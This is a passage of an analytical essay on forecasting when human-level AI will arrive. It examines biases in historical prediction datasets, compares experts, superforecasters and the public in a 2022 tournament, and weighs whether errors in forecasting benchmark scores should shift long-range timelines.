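The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the data had no column for expertise, and that the comparison had apparently used a column recording how people reached their predictions. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala, who made the comparison, both accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by occupation, the share that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. So the groups did differ, but AGI researchers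 were closer to futurists than to other AI researchers.

The range also came from the data. *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier post, started from the popular idea that forecasters favour 20 to 30 years, but found that 15 to 25 years fit the predictions better. A range chosen to fit a set of predictions will fit that set well, so researchers would need to test it on new ones.

The failed predictions are also weak evidence. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so one made in 1990 could have failed only if its date was within 22 years. Most long-range predictions were too recent to have failed. The failed group would therefore contain mainly short- and medium-range predictions even if forecasters did not favour them.

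These data also can't show that predictions have put AI 20 years away for generations. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the expected wait. That could mean the wait has barely changed, but only six predictions date from before 1980, and most come from the last decade or two of the data. AI Impacts had already removed duplicates, survey medians and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

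People who expect AI soon may also be more likely to say so publicly. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that such effects make the median published date too early by less than ten years, and suggests trusting surveys somewhat more. The Expert Survey doesn't fit a fixed habit of predicting AI about 20 years away, which would have kept the expected wait for HLMI roughly constant. The wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The last two waits, 24 and 18 years, are within Armstrong and Sotala's range, so the habit could still have some influence.

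### Who did best on the same questions?

The 2022 tournament allows the fairest comparison because experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered the same questions. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The public sample, though educated, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

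Combining forecasts helped more than choosing the right group. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat a simple formula that continued the existing trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a formula that assumed nothing would change. Both formulas benefited from questions about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that changed slowly, but assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts of the AI benchmarks.

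On AI questions alone, the tournament's experts did better than its superforecasters, but contests run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had the opposite result. In 2021 he asked professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU, and he later ran a second contest for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it by more. One possible reason is that experts who volunteer for a four-month tournament on existential risk may expect faster progress than other AI researchers.

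AI Digest's respondents predicted benchmark results well, but neither superforecasters nor senior researchers took the same survey as a group, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse. People who were still forecasting after o3 came out also had an advantage. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Those rankings are impressive, but they cover only staff who agreed to share their names. None of these comparisons covers Metaculus or the prediction markets.

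### Should short-range errors move long-range dates?

The experts and superforecasters who underestimated progress on AI benchmarks may have forecast HLMI too late for the same reason. One could correct for this by shortening their forecast wait in proportion. If progress on a test was 1.5 times as fast as forecast, a 24-year wait for HLMI would become 16 years. The AI Futures Project made the reverse correction when it lengthened its scenario's timeline.

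This works only if the error on the test also applies to everything else that HLMI requires. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, while Eli Lifland expects it much sooner. According to Epoch AI, a crucial disagreement between them is over how much evidence benchmarks provide of progress towards HLMI. Someone with Erdil's view could predict next year's scores perfectly and still expect HLMI to arrive late. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and that companies may optimise for them or train on the test material. A high score can then be weaker evidence of ability at other work than it seems.

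In AI Digest's data, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on a year of benchmarks as those who expected it later, so the results do little to show which group is right about HLMI. The first group scored −0.014 on average and the second 0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The AI Futures Project remarks that, because the respondents were about right on benchmarks, one might naively conclude that the world is on track for their median HLMI date of 2030, but the same reasoning would support the later dates too.

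The tournament suggests roughly how large a justified correction might be. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a median date for advanced AI of 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among AI experts, though only nine experts answered. A reader who trusted both groups equally might start from the midpoint, 2053. If the benchmark results favour the experts by 2.8 to 1, the experts should get 74% of the weight, and the date moves to about 2050. If the four results had been independent, the odds would have been 65 to 1 and the date would have moved to 2046. Even the smaller correction assumes that the group with better benchmark forecasts also has better long-range judgment, but the tournament found no link between individuals' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

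One tournament question closer to AGI is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, far more than any single benchmark has. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (99% against 91%), which is almost no evidence about which group to trust.
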